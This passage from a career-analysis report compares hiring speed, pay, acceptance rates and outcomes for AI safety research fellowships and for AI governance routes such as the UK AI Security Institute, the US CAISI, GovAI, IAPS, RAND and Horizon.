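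Many of the researchers these institutes recruit do the same work as alignment researchers at companies and nonprofits, but their employer is part of the civil service. If the institutes can hire them quickly, government hiring doesn't have to be slow.

### Who can apply, and how

Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. They then do one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews. The stages in one of the institute's technical adverts include a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment and a final meeting with senior leaders. Candidates for policy and operations posts don't take coding tests, though some give a presentation or do a take-home task.

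AISI doesn't seem to publish how long its hiring process takes. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates government recruitment, has said that sought-after AI specialists have come to expect one week from application to starting work, but this is their expectation of employers in general, not a record of AISI's hiring.

Foreign researchers have a much better chance at AISI than at a US agency. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, and it sponsors visas. For other posts it has to apply the civil service's nationality rules, so candidates need Commonwealth citizenship, a settled right to live in the UK or some other qualifying status. An American could therefore be eligible for a machine-learning engineering job at AISI but not a policy job.

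Security checks limit this openness. In *Expression of Interest*, an advert for its cyber and autonomous systems team, AISI requires a criminal record check and the government's basic personnel check. It also strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level of vetting usually requires ten years. Not every role needs vetting, but an engineer who has just moved to the UK could get a visa and still lose out to someone who has lived there longer.

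### The rule that the regulator relaxed

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. A department advertises the post, anyone eligible can apply, and the department has to appoint the best candidate. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Civil Service Commission can exempt an appointment from this rule if the needs of the civil service justify it.

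AISI raised its recruitment problem with the regulator in 2024, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT, AISI's parent department, asked for an exemption, saying that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the rest of government didn't have people with the necessary skills.

The commission responded by piloting what it calls class approvals. Without one, a department that wants to exempt a very senior or highly paid appointment has to ask the commission about each person separately, and a company may hire the candidate while the department waits for an answer. With a class approval, the commission agrees in advance to a type of post and a way of choosing people for it. AISI can then appoint anyone who meets those conditions and report the appointment afterwards.

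One condition of the exemption was that AISI hold several technical and behavioral interviews, so managers can't simply give jobs to people they know. The commission first allowed a small number of posts, monitored how AISI used them, and later allowed more. It has since extended the method to other organizations.

The commission recorded 234 breaches of the recruitment rules in 2024–25, up from 71 the year before, but attributed the increase to an audit that caught breaches departments hadn't reported. One common breach was appointing people by exception on high salaries without approval, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*

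The Civil Service Commission publishes the most senior of these exceptions. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at AISI whom the department reported between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally for directors, but the list also includes people whose salary alone puts them at that level, which is presumably why research engineers are on it. Eleven of the 15 do research, data science or software engineering. The others include a chief information security officer and the head of testing.

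All 15 appointments are for 24 months. A department needs the commission's approval to extend an exceptional appointment beyond the agreed limit, so people who enter this way have a full-time government job but can't count on keeping it.

### Almost double the salary

AISI also pays technical staff far more than most civil servants. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to a base salary, and its adverts for technical posts give these amounts:

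| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salaries look like ordinary civil service pay. The Level 3 base is within the range DSIT offered a policy advisor, and the Level 4 base is within its range for a senior advisor. The allowance raises pay above those levels, and at Level 7 it is almost as large as the base. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but it doesn't count toward their pension. The government's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, which at Level 7 is about £21,600, or 15% of base and allowance combined.

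This arrangement lets the government pay researchers more without raising the salary of everyone at the same grade. Companies still pay more, and even the top level is far below the $350,000 minimum for Anthropic's Residency. A newcomer would find it easier to choose AISI over a MATS extension, since even Level 3 comes with a pension and a contract.

### A government job after research training

MATS and LASR Labs both list AISI among their alumni's employers. Some LASR Labs participants have had a supervisor from AISI who could later recommend them for a job there.

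A technical person doesn't always have to choose between research and government. Suppose an engineer applied to LASR Labs at the deadline in September 2026, finished the program on April 9, 2027 and started at AISI three months later. She would be working for the British government less than ten months after her first application, without taking a policy route. The three months are a guess, and AISI doesn't seem to publish how many of its staff came through training programs.

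Someone who joins the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) might not have the same managers for long, because several of its leaders have changed roles or left. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Jade Leung, who helped build AISI's research teams and negotiate its hiring exemption, stepped back as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She remains as vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. AISI's careers page also includes praise from two people it describes as its former chief scientist and former research director.

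### The US center: faster rules, much less money

The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce.

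CAISI can skip some of the slowest parts of federal hiring. It advertised a research post under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. According to the advert, the hiring manager receives the applications of everyone who meets the minimum qualifications. Personnel staff don't rank the applicants, and veterans get no preference. The four essay questions are optional and unscored.

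The post doesn't suit a complete beginner, because applicants need a year of technical experience equivalent to work at GS-12. A degree can't replace that year, but unpaid work counts towards it. These rules would help an engineer who has spent a year on serious research projects more than a new PhD who has never built anything with a team.

NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a listing for the same job, gives a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 and an application window of February 3 to 23. This is similar to ordinary federal pay for experienced staff, so CAISI has faster hiring rules but apparently no equivalent of AISI's allowance. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a reform brief from the America First Policy Institute, argues that pay caps, slow hiring and rules requiring officials to sell investments make the government uncompetitive with industry.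 It calls on Congress to create a separate hiring authority for AI experts.

The job isn't very secure either. CAISI can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, but it may first impose a one-year trial. At the end of that year the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest.

People can also work with the center without becoming federal employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* covers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, as well as ordinary jobs. The center has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so an engineer at an AI company might not have to move.

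The center's budget limits how many people it can hire. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank that considers the center badly under-resourced, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. Even the higher figure would cover fewer than 100 salaries of $160,000, with nothing left for computing, benefits or offices.

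Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department reversed its decision while Burns was still onboarding. The department gave no specific reason, though the administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time. Chris Fall, who got the job instead, resigned within months, and the center still had no permanent director in early November.

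Other staff have left. In October the White House was planning to take three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. By November officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the center had stopped publishing its research. Some observers hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money, but others fear political interference with its findings, which would put off many of the researchers it wants to hire.

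### The European AI Office

The European AI Office also relies heavily on temporary staff, though its contracts can last up to three times as long as the exceptional appointments at AISI. EU institutions normally require contract staff to be citizens of a member state, so the AI Office can't recruit as widely for technical posts as AISI can.

It has a stronger reason than AISI to hire lawyers and policy specialists, because it enforces a law. The roughly 40 openings it expects in 2027 suggest that a public body can recruit a sizable group of AI staff, but they don't indicate how long a successful applicant will wait to start.

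### How much of the delay is avoidable

The British and American exemptions suggest that particular rules cause much of the delay in government hiring. The commission could already grant exceptions, so ministers didn't have to pass a new law to help AISI. Direct-hire authority lets CAISI skip the ranking stage that other federal applicants must go through.

Both exemptions depend on scarcity, however, so they are hard to extend to ordinary policy jobs. DSIT could argue that the rest of government lacked AISI's skills, but that argument would be harder to make for DSIT's own policy advisor post, which required neither a degree nor experience with AI. Many people could do that job well, so the regulator has little reason to waive open competition for it.

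The exemptions cover some governance work. CAISI advertised under direct-hire authority for a partnerships manager, a social scientist who would handle relations with AI companies and see technical guidelines through to completion. One of AISI's 15 listed appointments was a technical engagement lead. Someone with policy skills and enough technical knowledge might therefore enter government AI policy work faster through one of these institutes than through a ministry.

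Open competition also protects newcomers because it stops managers from filling public jobs with their friends. People without contacts have the most to lose if it disappears. AISI reduces the risk of favouritism by advertising its posts and interviewing candidates several times. The commission can monitor a small number of such appointments, but it would find it much harder to supervise thousands across the civil service.

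Small, new government teams can also be slow to hire. DSIT, AISI's parent department, also had an Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for civil servants. In June 2025 it had only 46 of its promised 70 staff, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which drew on a Financial Times story. It had spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year, which the department blamed mainly on recruitment delays. The incubator may have lacked AISI's exemption, paid less or appealed to fewer people.

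The US center had the opposite problem. It was allowed to hire quickly, but it had a small budget and went through a series of leaders. AISI had an exemption, high pay and strong political support, and its growth probably depended on all three. There are too few such bodies to tell which mattered most.

AISI's growth also doesn't show how easily newcomers get in. AISI asked for the exemption to recruit "the best people in the world", and the commission's published list covers only senior or highly paid appointments. The Level 3 salary suggests that AISI also hires more junior people, but AISI would need to publish its recruits' backgrounds to show how many came straight from training.

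The earliest appointments on the commission's list should run out around April 2027. By then AISI may have completed its move to the Cabinet Office, which will presumably need the same permission that DSIT had. Someone will then have to decide whether to extend these appointments, open the posts to competition or let experienced researchers leave.

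## Think tanks and university policy centers: the middle route

People can also work on AI policy without joining a government. Think tanks study policy problems, propose solutions and try to persuade officials to adopt them. University policy centers, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), do similar work. A researcher at either has entered AI governance but doesn't yet have a government policy career.

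Many people take jobs at think tanks and university policy centers to prepare for government work. 80,000 Hours considers junior think tank posts especially useful for people who later want to work in Congress or the executive branch, because they can publish, learn a subject and meet people in Washington. Some officials move to research organizations when their party loses power and return to government later.

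### What the researchers do

American companies have become more interested in building data centers in the United Arab Emirates, but it wasn't clear whether building there was cheaper. Amelia Michael, who held a one-year visiting post at GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, compared the costs of a large data center in the United States and the Emirates and found them about the same. The estimates are provisional, since nobody had yet built one that big in the Emirates, but they suggest that companies have other reasons to go there, such as subsidies or fear of delays at home. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents this as one of the year's main pieces of research. It is typical of the work in that it answers a question officials face and is short enough for them to use.

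RAND, the federal research contractor, advertises for AI policy researchers to design studies, interview people affected by a policy, review earlier work, draft briefs and memos, and sometimes produce an analysis at short notice. Much of this work resembles a Senate staffer's, although a think tank researcher has more time for each question and can publish the answer.

Newcomers can apply for advertised jobs, but many come in through fellowships. Horizon also places its junior fellows in think tanks. *Techies Wanted*, a guide for people with technical backgrounds, argues that most AI policy roles don't require a long political history or unusually good social skills. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on contacts and thinks 20 to 30 informal conversations are normal for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington.

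### GovAI: 18,000 applications and about 80 fellows

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 and now runs three-month fellowships in both cities where it operates. Fellows on the research track spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a question with a supervisor and write a report, article or op-ed.

Applications for the Washington round that starts on January 18, 2027 closed on July 12, 2026. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, applicants send a written application, and some then take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. GovAI scheduled a paid work test for August, interviews and reference checks for September, and decisions for October. A fellow who applied at the deadline will start just over six months later and finish about nine months after applying.

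The previous round was much quicker. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* had a March 1 application deadline and ran from June 8 to August 28. Anyone who got a job as soon as it ended took about six months from application to job.

The Washington fellowship pays $21,000, or $1,750 a week. This is slightly more than MATS will pay in the same months, though MATS also provides housing. GovAI requires no degree and welcomes undergraduates. Fellows in Washington must already have the right to work in the United States but don't have to be citizens. In London, GovAI pays £12,000 and can sponsor a three-month visa, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

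The hardest step is getting in. In 2025, GovAI received 18,000 applications, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and hosted 81 fellows. (The director's introduction gives 74, perhaps because it excludes part-time participants.) If all those applications were for the fellowship, about 0.45% led to a place. By comparison, 5.7% of MATS applicants got an offer for summer 2026.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference for a serious candidate. GovAI counts applications, so anyone who applied to several rounds would be counted more than once. Some people who applied in 2025 were also seeking places in 2026. A program open to almost any background will also attract more casual applicants than one that tests coding. These factors are still unlikely to account for a twelvefold gap.

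### IAPS: remote places for people outside the United States

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, is similarly selective. It chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, or about 0.5%, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). IAPS counts applicants rather than applications, so repeat applications can't explain the low rate.

The next round of the IAPS AI Policy Fellowship has up to 45 places and runs from February 22 to May 14, 2027. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a selection process with a written task, a short recorded interview and a live interview, ending in early December. IAPS held an information session on September 10 and planned to answer initial applications by mid-October. Someone who applied between those dates would finish the program seven or eight months later. More than half of the previous group extended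 their fellowships by four to twelve weeks, and a similar extension would bring the total to as much as eleven months.

IAPS fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, with another $3,000 for people based in Washington or London. Everyone spends the first two weeks together in Washington and can then work remotely from many countries. IAPS doesn't sponsor work visas, but a researcher in India or Brazil might still be able to do most of the fellowship from home, which neither a US agency nor Anthropic's fellowship normally allows.

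IAPS doesn't require policy or technical experience, but some of its fellows have a great deal. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. Nine of those ten had worked for a government, an army or an international body, or held political office. One had been a senior official in the US Army's personnel department, and another had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office. The 28 also included a second-year undergraduate, so the program takes beginners as well as experienced people changing fields.

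### RAND: a bigger employer with longer posts

RAND's positions are closer to ordinary jobs. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology takes fellows at any level from undergraduate to mid-career, typically for six months, and can renew their fellowships for up to three years. RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists stipends of $40,000 to $200,000, plus help with health insurance, for fellows in the United States. The center also hires residents on fixed-term contracts. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) listed pay of $110,900 to $183,300 a year, which overlaps with the pay for technical staff at the US government's AI testing center.

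RAND's fellows must be able to obtain and keep a security clearance, which rules out most foreigners for its American posts. Applicants therefore face much less government vetting at small organizations like GovAI and IAPS than at a think tank that works closely with the government, as RAND does.

### Why entry can be quicker than in government

Selection isn't especially fast. GovAI's winter applicants wait longer to start than the 101 days the average federal hire took in fiscal 2024. The advantage of this route comes before and after selection.

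A think tank that likes a fellow's work and has the money can offer them a job without holding a public competition, ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. A federal agency would usually have to put the same person through ordinary hiring. As an IAPS fellow, Dave Banerjee wrote a report on how to stop people from tampering with AI systems, and he is now a researcher there. GovAI recently gave longer-term posts to three of its one-year visitors.

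One solid, widely read analysis of a specific technical issue can also quickly make someone a credible voice despite a short résumé, according to 80,000 Hours. The policy graduate who wanted to join the Commerce Department could write such an analysis of a chip export rule in her evenings, and a think tank could judge her on it.

### How many such programs there are

One author, who reviewed the field's hiring documents in April 2026, estimated that roughly 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy work on extreme AI risks. The author's best guess was that several hundred people, somewhere in the mid-hundreds, finish them each year. That guess is plausible. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026 and IAPS took 28, so the other programs would need to average 20 to 30 each for the total to reach 500.

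The author also found that at least a few of these programs accepted fewer people than they had room for. With acceptance rates near half a percent, this is hard to explain unless nearly all the applicants were unsuitable or the selectors missed good ones. The author leaned toward a shortage of people who met the basic requirements, but also thought that reviewers were missing promising candidates as they rushed through thousands of applications. Both could be true, in which case a well-prepared applicant's odds are much better than the overall rate, and a rejection is fairly weak evidence about ability.

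### Where the fellows go next

About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. The 60% figure is more useful than the higher ones from MATS and Horizon because GovAI says when it measured the outcome and doesn't count study or temporary work as a longer-term role. If the 2025 fellows match that rate, about one in 370 applications will have led to a longer-term governance role.

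GovAI doesn't publish how many of the 60% work in government, though it could presumably work this out from its first full database of alumni careers. The recent destinations it names include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Senate, several think tanks, and companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

For a complete list, the best source is a small one. IAPS reported the plans of all twelve people in its first group, who finished in October 2024:

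| Main next step | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Research at a think tank, nonprofit or university | 8 |
| Staying with a government agency or UN office | 2 |
| Joining a company (Microsoft) | 1 |
| Looking for a role in UK AI policy | 1 |

None of the twelve people on the list gave a new government job as their next step, and the two in public bodies already worked there. This is too small a group to generalize from, and some may have moved into government since, but the list suggests that a think tank fellowship leads first to another think tank.

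Some people do move into government. Markus Anderljung, who directs GovAI's policy and research work, was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. Sumaya Nur Adan, one of the twelve IAPS fellows, was a senior adviser on AI risk at the UK's technology department by the time IAPS published its list, but IAPS doesn't make clear whether she started there before or after the fellowship. She later co-founded a research center and began a doctorate at Oxford. In 2025, some of GovAI's one-year visitors went to the AI Security Institute.

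People also move from government to think tanks. Tom Steer spent six years in the British government, where he advised the AI Security Institute on its tests, then went to Yale and joined IAPS's 2026 group. Calvin Duff went from the Foreign Office to GovAI and then to IAPS. A think tank job lets people like them change subject without returning to an entry-level role, and they bring knowledge of government that newcomers lack.

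### Short contracts and a few large donors

Many of these posts are fixed-term. A newcomer might spend three months at IAPS, a year as a visitor at GovAI and another year or two at RAND, and still have no permanent job. 80,000 Hours warns that think tanks pay technical people much less than AI companies do, and that the gap grows with seniority.

Permanent staff depend on donors too. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double its 2024 spending. It names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as its institutional funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, effectively created Horizon and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. A newcomer could therefore get career advice, a fellowship and a first salary from organizations that rely on the same donor. If that donor changed its priorities, many of the jobs they might apply for next could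 disappear together. RAND is less exposed to this risk because federal agencies pay for research there, though government budgets can also be cut.

Think tank researchers are also further from decisions than officials are, because they can recommend a rule but someone in government has to adopt it. GovAI tries to bring its staff closer to decisions by lending them to public bodies, including the UK's technology department and the OECD. Its non-research track, for people seeking jobs in areas such as communications or program management, has included projects that the AI Security Institute proposed. A fellow on that track can be working for a government body within months of applying, without going through that body's hiring process.

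One benefit of the distance is that, as 80,000 Hours points out, it is much easier to correct a misguided think tank report than to reverse a harmful law.

### Too many researchers, too few advocates?

Some people in the field think it already has far too many researchers. In 2025, an advocate in Washington went through the websites of organizations working on US AI governance and counted the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The advocate relied on job titles and some quick judgments, and offered the list only on request. The count left out the advocate's ten colleagues, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the field's big donors had refused to fund them. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1.

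The advocate compared the field to a building site. A surveyor greatly helps a crew of 1,000, but if only two people are on the site, both should be building. The advocate argued that AI policy research has an effect only after somebody turns an idea into a draft law and somebody else persuades politicians to pass it. So few people do this persuading that most ideas have no effect, however good they are. The advocate would have most of the field meet politicians, and perhaps 10% or 20% draft laws.

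There is some evidence that politicians lack basic information that people could give them without doing new research. In December 2024, the advocate met staff from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. *Techies Wanted* passes on a similar story about an influential policymaker who didn't know that modifying a finished AI model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Learning this apparently persuaded the policymaker to support limits on releasing some models openly.

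One reply is that researchers talk to politicians too. IAPS reports that two bills in Congress, one to track advanced chips and one to reward people who report chip smuggling, drew on its work. The advocate had allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still left almost three researchers per advocate. But those numbers were guesses, and a researcher who knows how chip tracking works may be more persuasive on that subject than a professional advocate.

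Another reply is that many proposals are too vague to pass or enforce. *Techies Wanted* cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which told agencies to write guidance on testing AI systems when it was still unclear what good guidance would contain. Advocates can't fill that gap by holding more meetings. The advocate's complaint, though, was mostly about papers that list risks or categories without recommending any action.

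The two sides disagree most about how much harm a rough law would do. The advocate thinks almost any policy would be better than leaving AI companies alone, and that political pressure affects what passes more than careful drafting does. 80,000 Hours worries more about the details. It cites the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which mainly dealt with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the bigger problem. AI changes faster than the drug trade, so a badly designed AI law could become useless even sooner.

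The opioid case is a good reason for careful research before a law passes, but it doesn't justify having three researchers for every advocate. That count is rough, but unless it is badly wrong, the field needs more people who can explain a proposal to a busy politician. Not every researcher has to switch to advocacy, since many would be poor at it.

Training programs have begun to respond. GovAI and IAPS both now have tracks for people who don't want to do research, and GovAI lists staff who deal with policymakers among the field's most sought-after. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* is a part-time program, running from September 2026 to February 2027, in which people take their own policy idea to decision makers and try to build support for it. It pays only $5,000, but fellows can keep their jobs while they find out whether they are good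 at persuading people.

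## The routes timed on the same basis, and why they differ

A fair comparison of research and policy has to treat a MATS fellowship and a Horizon placement alike, since both are full-time paid work for a fixed term. It also needs two times for every route: the wait until a person is working full-time for pay, even as a fellow, and the earliest point at which an ordinary job could follow. Counted from the application deadline, they are:

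| Route | Wait for paid full-time work | Training | Earliest ordinary job | Acceptance rate | Formal requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 4½ months | 12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | 8 months, or 14–20 with an extension | 5.7% | None |
| Anthropic Fellows, July 2026 | 2½ months | 4 months | 6½ months | About 1.6% (second-hand) | Right to work in the US, UK or Canada |
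| LASR Labs, January 2027 | Under 4 months | 13 weeks | 6½ months | About 4% | None |
| US federal agency | About 3 months, for the application that succeeds | None | The same | Not published | Usually US citizenship; education or experience sets the grade |
| Horizon, 2026 round | About 10 months | 10 weeks part-time, before the start | 22 months | Not published | Right to work in the US; 3 years' experience or a PhD for government posts |
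| UK AI Security Institute | Not published | None | Not published | Not published | Few nationality limits for technical posts; security checks |
| GovAI, Washington, summer 2026 | Just over 3 months | 12 weeks | 6 months | About 0.45% of applications | Right to work in the US |

ARENA has no row because a five-week course rarely leads straight to a job.

For the fellowships, the earliest date assumes that a job starts as soon as the program ends, but most fellows have to look for one first. GovAI counts its alumni's jobs a year after the fellowship, so some alumni may have needed up to 18 months to get from application to job.

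Even so, the research routes aren't consistently faster than the governance routes. GovAI's summer fellowship can lead to a job as quickly as LASR Labs or Anthropic's program, and much more quickly than MATS does for the three quarters of its fellows who take an extension. Horizon is the slowest program in the table.

### A MATS applicant and a Horizon applicant

Suppose two people were accepted, one to MATS and the other to Horizon. The first applied on January 18, 2026, and the second on August 28, 2025, the deadlines for their respective programs.

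| Months after the deadline | MATS applicant | Horizon applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Gets an offer | Gets an offer |
| 4–5 | Starts full-time paid research | Starts part-time training and keeps their old job |
| 7–8 | Finishes the main program in August 2026 | Looks for a host |
| 10 | Is in an extension, or in a first job | Starts full-time in a policy office, around July 2026 |
| 14 | Finishes a six-month extension | Is still in the policy office |
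| 20 | Finishes a twelve-month extension | Is still in the policy office |
| 22 | | Finishes a one-year placement |

If fellowships count as entering the field, the researcher enters about five and a half months sooner than the policy entrant. If they don't, a researcher who takes an extension still enters two to eight months sooner. Both gaps are small compared with the length of a degree. Counting the MATS fellowship as a job but not the Horizon placement would make research look almost five times as fast (4½ months against 22). Doing the reverse would make policy look four to ten months faster.

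Most of Horizon's ten-month wait goes on selection, training and finding a host, and little of it on government paperwork. Horizon can also move much faster. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised with a deadline of July 22, 2026, places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible, presumably because they need less training.

The gap is probably wider for positions with authority. A policy graduate who joins an agency at GS-9 needs at least five years to reach GS-15, while research organizations have no such minimum. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded an AI safety startup by the time applications for summer 2026 opened. The program was only about four years old then, so they had become founders quickly.

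A founder of a small safety organization doesn't decide what a government or a large AI company does, though. Most research leads have a PhD, which also takes years, and nobody seems to have measured how long MATS alumni take to become research leads. So while agencies clearly promote slowly, it is much less clear how much faster people advance in research.

### What rejection adds

These timelines describe people who got in at the first attempt, and most applicants don't. Suppose someone makes six applications a year and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one place in the first year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. After two years it is 46%, and it passes 50% with the fourteenth application, about 28 months in. By then, a MATS fellow who got in at the first attempt would have finished even a year-long extension.

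Advice about how long it takes to enter research may partly reflect a time when it was easier to get in. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment that appears to come from MATS staff. Two independent applications would give a 55% chance of a place at the 2022 rate and an 8% chance at the 2025 rate.

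It isn't clear that tougher selection has produced better fellows. According to the same comment, mentors' ratings have consistently risen, but the unsigned analysis of MATS selection found them almost flat, at 7.2 to 7.5 out of ten, over the four cohorts before summer 2026. If the ratings are flat, many of the people MATS now rejects could probably do the work.

The 26% and 46% also hold only if the applications are independent, meaning that one rejection doesn't make the next more likely. That is unrealistic, because the same person sends all six, with the same record and often the same referees. Programs also look for similar skills, as a reader of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* pointed out. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to seven programs, two of which (MATS and Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley)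 accepted the same references and the same coding test, so a poor score could hurt both applications.

Applicants' chances also differ greatly. One reader of Pivotal's guide, *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, suspected that a few people have a very good chance at each program while most have almost none. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, ten have a 32% chance with each application and the other 90 have a 2% chance. The average is still 5%, but only 19% would have a place after six applications, and only 29% after twelve. The strong applicants get in early, and further rounds do little for the rest. Treating each application as an independent chance at the average rate therefore overstates the chances of applicants as a group, though it understates those of the strong minority.

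In this example, someone with six rejections should expect only about a 2.4% chance with the seventh application, because nearly all the strong applicants have left the pool. The evidence from MATS points the other way, since returning applicants did more than twice as well as first-timers in summer 2026. Either people improve between attempts or the weaker ones stop applying. Most of the advantage came from getting through the early rounds. Among people who reached mentor review on the experimental track, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

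How far an application gets is worth more attention than the final decision. Someone who keeps reaching interviews probably has much better odds than 5% and should keep applying. Someone who is rejected at every first screen would do better to spend the next few months on a research project than on six more applications.

yeedrag looks like one of the strong applicants. Astra and ERA, a research fellowship, both made offers, and LASR Labs issued an invitation to its final interview. If each of the six more selective programs had offered an independent 5% chance, two or more offers would have been about a one-in-30 result. (People with good results are also more likely to write about them.) The seventh program, a part-time online one called SPAR, accepted about 18% of applicants. It first rejected yeedrag from every project, apparently through a misunderstanding, and reversed the decision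 after two mentors asked what had happened.

The seven applications took yeedrag about 60 hours in total, from three hours for one program to 22 for MATS. That is a modest amount of time for a student, but applying can be a poor use of time for someone with a good job. In one example in Pivotal's guide, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of a £7,500 stipend, values the career benefits at £8,000 and would give up £3,000 of other income. The chance is worth £250, and applying takes £80 of the student's time. A professional has a 10% chance of the same stipend and values the benefits at £10,000, but would give up £16,000 in salary. That chance is worth £150, less than the £180 of time spent applying. Both results depend mostly on the value of the career benefits, which applicants have to guess.

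Applicants to research programs can also try more often, because MATS and Anthropic run several cohorts a year, while Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS each recruit only once a year. Even if someone had an independent 5% chance at each of those three, applying to all of them would give only a 14% chance a year of getting into at least one. US citizens can also apply for federal vacancies and think tank fellowships.

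### Money, vetting and the number of posts

Paid training helps explain why research and policy fellowships are both easier for a newcomer than an ordinary agency vacancy, where nobody pays the applicant until the first day of work. Donors fund MATS in research and GovAI and Horizon in policy, and Anthropic pays its own research fellows. Because both fields have funded fellowships, funding doesn't explain why they differ in speed.

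Citizenship rules mostly determine who can use a route, and add little to how long it takes. They don't delay an American at all. They shut most foreigners out of US agencies, but Anthropic's fellowship excludes many foreigners too. Horizon has been more flexible than the agencies where it places people. For its 2025 round it accepted green card holders and foreign students with temporary permission to work after a US degree, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*

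The Federal News Network commentary *Federal hiring reform will stall at the HR-Personnel Security handoff* (2026) predicts that background checks will hold up the government's attempt to speed up hiring. That is plausible, since most of the recent changes affect how agencies assess and rank candidates. A top secret clearance alone can easily take longer than the wait to start at MATS.

The number of posts affects an applicant's odds much more than it affects the timing. GovAI is quick for the people it accepts, but it accepts fewer than one in 200 applicants. A newcomer who looks only at the timetable could easily prefer GovAI to a slower route with far better odds.

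### Why employers want to see people work first

Employers in both fields find it hard to judge newcomers from a résumé. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. The resulting report, an update to MATS's May 2024 *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, mostly concerns technical work, and MATS calls it a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

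According to the interviewees, the main obstacle to hiring in technical organizations is a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each senior person can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when the organization has money for more staff. Organizations therefore hire very selectively and look for people who can work with little help from the start. Some larger organizations had senior staff with time to supervise, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring.

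MATS, however, accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for its winter 2026 program, compared with all of them in summer 2022. Plenty of researchers are evidently willing to guide a newcomer for three months. Some of them may not be good enough, and supervising a permanent employee is a bigger commitment. The shortage seems to be of trusted people with time to manage staff, rather than of people willing to help.

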